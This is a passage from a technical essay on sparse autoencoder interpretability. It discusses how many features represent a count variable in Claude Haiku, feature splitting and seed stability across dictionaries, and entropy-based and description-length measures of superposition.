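The researchers chose the width of the attractive zone to match the error of their probes. The simulation therefore shows what shape follows from a given resolution and number of dimensions, but it doesn't explain why Haiku has that resolution. The simulation also has no dictionary, so the ripples don't depend on how many features an autoencoder uses to describe the curve.

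### How many counts Haiku can tell apart

A more direct way to measure compression is to ask how much the network's activity reveals about the count. The logistic probes had a root mean square error of five characters, which allows a rough estimate that is not in the paper. If all 150 counts are equally likely and the error is Gaussian with the same spread everywhere, the information is

log₂ 150 − ½ log₂(2πe × 5²) ≈ 7.2 − 4.4 ≈ 2.9 bits.

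Specifying a count exactly takes 7.2 bits, and the error leaves 4.4 of them unknown. The remaining 2.9 bits can distinguish about seven levels without error, each about 21 characters wide. That is close to the 20-character width of the two count features whose ranges the paper gives.

The estimate changes with its assumptions, but not by much:

- Low counts are more common in the synthetic text. If each line width contributes the same amount of text, the estimate falls to about 2.4 bits, or five levels.
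- The error probably grows along the line. If it grows as the square root of the count, with the same root mean square over equally likely counts, the estimate rises to about 3.1 bits, or between eight and nine levels.
- For an error of a given size, the Gaussian shape leaves the most uncertainty. Any other shape would mean that the activity carries more information, and so would a better probe.

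Five to nine levels is close to ten features, which suggests that the number of features tracks resolution. Suppose the ten features peak at equal intervals along the line, about 17 characters apart. Someone who knew only which two features were active could guess the midpoint between their peaks, with an error of 4.8 characters. Combined with Haiku's own error of five, this gives a total of 6.9. With twenty features the total would be 5.5, and even an unlimited number could not bring it below five. A dictionary with ten features is therefore already near the point where adding more would reveal little more about the true count.

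Curvature could link the number of features to the precision of the network's estimate. If the network bends the curve only as sharply as that precision justifies, a less precise estimate means a gentler curve, which needs fewer features to cover it.

However, the dictionary is trained to reconstruct Haiku's estimate, including its errors, not the true count. A single vector's position on the curve may be much more precise than five characters either way, and the training loss does not limit an autoencoder to the resolution of the estimate. One rough match between two numbers could also be a coincidence.

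The estimate of the count sharpens from layer to layer, so training a separate dictionary on each layer would test whether the number of features rises with resolution. If it does, later layers should have more count features with narrower ranges. If the sparsity penalty sets the number instead, changing the penalty should change the number of features without changing the probe error.

### Dictionaries of three sizes

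Gurnee and colleagues found count features with very similar activation ranges in three dictionaries of different sizes. In all three, the ranges widened along the line in the same way, and the decoder directions were fairly consistent and showed the same ringing. They call this division of the line "in some sense" canonical, and take it as a sign that the endless tiling in Michaud and colleagues' allocation model does not occur here.

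But some features do split. Three features respond at counts of about 20 to 45. One is active in lines of every width, another is more active in long lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. If every range had three such features, the family would have 30 features and still divide the count into the same ten ranges. The set of ranges stayed stable across the three dictionaries, but the number of features could still grow.

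The splits also indicate that these features describe more than a curve. A feature that depends on both the count and the line width covers a patch of a surface, and many more tiles can fit on a surface than on a curve.

Splitting of this kind is common. In a 2023 study of sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

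Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, retell that example and use "canonical" in a stricter sense than the Haiku study. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. They tested public and newly trained dictionaries for completeness and atomicity.

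To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, researchers inserted features from a larger one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these unmatched features usually reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information entirely. Adding features with close matches usually made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced the old ones, because otherwise the combined dictionary represented the same information twice.

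To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from an average of four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The rebuilt directions captured 55% of the variance, so the breakdown was only partial.

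These tests cannot distinguish a composite concept from an extra tile. Suppose one dictionary covers a circle with eight evenly spaced features and a larger one uses sixteen. Each new tile is 22.5 degrees from two old ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to both, well above the study's threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. The new tile would look like a mixture of the two old features, and a second autoencoder could reconstruct its direction from theirs. But a value halfway between two others is no more composite than they are. Leask and colleagues allow for this when they describe such features as either interpolations or compositions.

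### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ if training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two dictionaries to maximise the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

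By this standard, two dictionaries with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two dictionaries with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. When the researchers compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

The overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew and when more features could be active at once, but rose with longer training. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Many of the features that appeared in only one run had clear meanings, so a single dictionary leaves out features that a person could easily interpret.

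Gerasimov and colleagues found much more agreement in GPT-2, where the average feature reappeared in about 75% of other runs. Their dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and they required only similar decoder directions for a match. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, so the agreement on the trained model comes largely from what the model learned.

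Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that features in crowded parts of a dictionary, where many directions describe the same region, were more likely to recur across runs. They had expected these features to be the least stable, as one would expect if tiling made features unstable. They studied TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M and measured crowding as a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Ranking features by crowding alone placed a stable feature above an unstable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by how often features were active.

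Feature directions are more likely to match by accident in a crowded region, so Lim and colleagues also compared when the features were active. Stable features and their partners in other runs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, and the agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions.

The median correlation between a stable feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was at most 0.03. Overlapping tiles should have a higher correlation. For example, if a variable is rarely present and neighbouring features have triangular tuning curves that each reach zero at the other's peak, their activations have a correlation of about 0.25. Most crowding in these dictionaries is therefore probably not tiling with overlapping ranges, although the dictionaries could contain a few tiled variables without much effect on the median.

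None of these comparisons measures how many features represent one variable in each run, and that number could stay the same even if the tiles shifted. To study compression, it would be more useful to repeat the training on one model several times and count the features for a known variable in each run.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

The curve rebuilt from Haiku's ten count features closely matches the original, but good reconstruction alone doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right units. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this with synthetic data where the right answer was known. Each data point was a sum of a few of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. In some versions, Plascencia made certain directions appear only with a partner, to see whether the autoencoder would merge the two.

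Plascencia trained 200 L1 autoencoders under a protocol fixed in advance. None recovered all 256 directions or merged a pair. Reconstruction error was at most about 0.1% of the data's average squared length, but even in the best setting, only 3.6% of the original directions had their own feature with a cosine of at least 0.95. Another 3,300 autoencoders, trained with small random batches as is usual in practice, reached at most 4.6% in any setting. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

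The autoencoders used far more features per data point than the data required. Each point contained only four to eight of the original directions, but on average between 75 and 123 of the dictionary's 256 features were active. With more active features than the space has dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct nearly any vector in the space without learning how the data arose, so it is not meaningfully sparse.

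Dictionaries for language models usually work in a very different range. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues studied most closely had 64 active features in 768 dimensions. Plascencia's threshold for a match is also much stricter than the 0.7 used in the seed comparisons, and the synthetic data contain separate directions, with no curves to tile. The low recovery rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for real dictionaries. The experiment does show that low reconstruction error is not evidence that the number of features matches the number of things in the data.

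### Measuring compression by feature activity

Some researchers try to get a measure of compression from the whole dictionary by considering how active its features are. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, first calculate each feature's share p_i of the total activation across many inputs. They then take the Shannon entropy of these shares and define

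F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

F is the number of "effective features". It is 100 when 100 features have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 when one feature accounts for nearly all of it. Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives ψ, the paper's measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons, so the features have to interfere with one another.

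The measure worked well on small networks, where the correct value could be calculated directly from the weights. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 inputs into five neurons. The values they obtained from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct values.

In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 features were sometimes active, but the effective number of features, F, was 5,600. F is lower because rare and weak features add little to the entropy. The paper also reports a peak of 10,000 effective features for the same layer, or 20 per neuron, and doesn't explain why the two effective counts differ.

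The researchers asked whether F would level off as the dictionary grew, and compared the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on a small logical task and described it with dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 features. F levelled off with an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, but kept growing with a penalty of 0.01. With a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features altogether. So for the same network, whether F levels off depends partly on the penalty.

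Tiling raises F. If n features equally divide the activation of one feature that had a share q of the total, H rises by q ln n and F grows by a factor of n^q. Suppose a common variable has 1% of the total activation in a dictionary with F = 5,600. Replacing its one feature with ten equal tiles adds nine features to the dictionary but about 130 to F. For a variable with only 0.01% of the activation, the same change adds about 1.3 to F. If ten equal tiles replaced each feature in the dictionary, F and ψ would both be ten times as high, even though the network had not changed.

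F also doesn't depend on which features are active together. Four features that serve as coordinates for a circle contribute as much to F as four tiles with equal shares. Interpreting F as the number of neurons needed to avoid interference doesn't work for tiles. Under that interpretation, ten equal tiles would need ten neurons, but the count curve fits mostly into six dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that feature splitting inflates F, and recommend using F only to compare networks under identical autoencoder settings. Even that comparison can mislead if one network's manifolds bend more, since the same settings might then produce more tiles for the same number of variables. They suggest that future measures could count only the features that remain independent across dictionary sizes. For tiles, such a rule would have to allow for features that describe the same variable but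 are rarely active together.

Measures based on description length instead count the bits needed to write down the network's activity to a given precision. Bereska and colleagues credit this approach to Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024), who treated features as a code for activations and looked for autoencoders that balance accuracy against the complexity of the description.

In principle, this kind of measure handles tiling better. Suppose a position on a circle has to be accurate to one degree. With four features, identifying the two active ones takes 2 bits and narrows the position to a 90-degree range. Specifying the position within that range takes another 6.5 bits. With 24 features, identifying the active pair takes 4.6 bits, and specifying the position within the remaining 15 degrees takes 3.9. The total is 8.5 bits in both cases, because finer tiling only moves information from how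 strongly the features activate to which ones are active.

This balance holds only if the code adapts to the shorter stretches. If the code uses the same fixed number of bits for the strength of every active feature, the description looks longer with the larger dictionary. The description also has to include the decoder directions, and 24 directions take more bits than four. For a single circle, both effects make the description shorter with the smaller dictionary, whereas the L1 loss is lower with the larger one.
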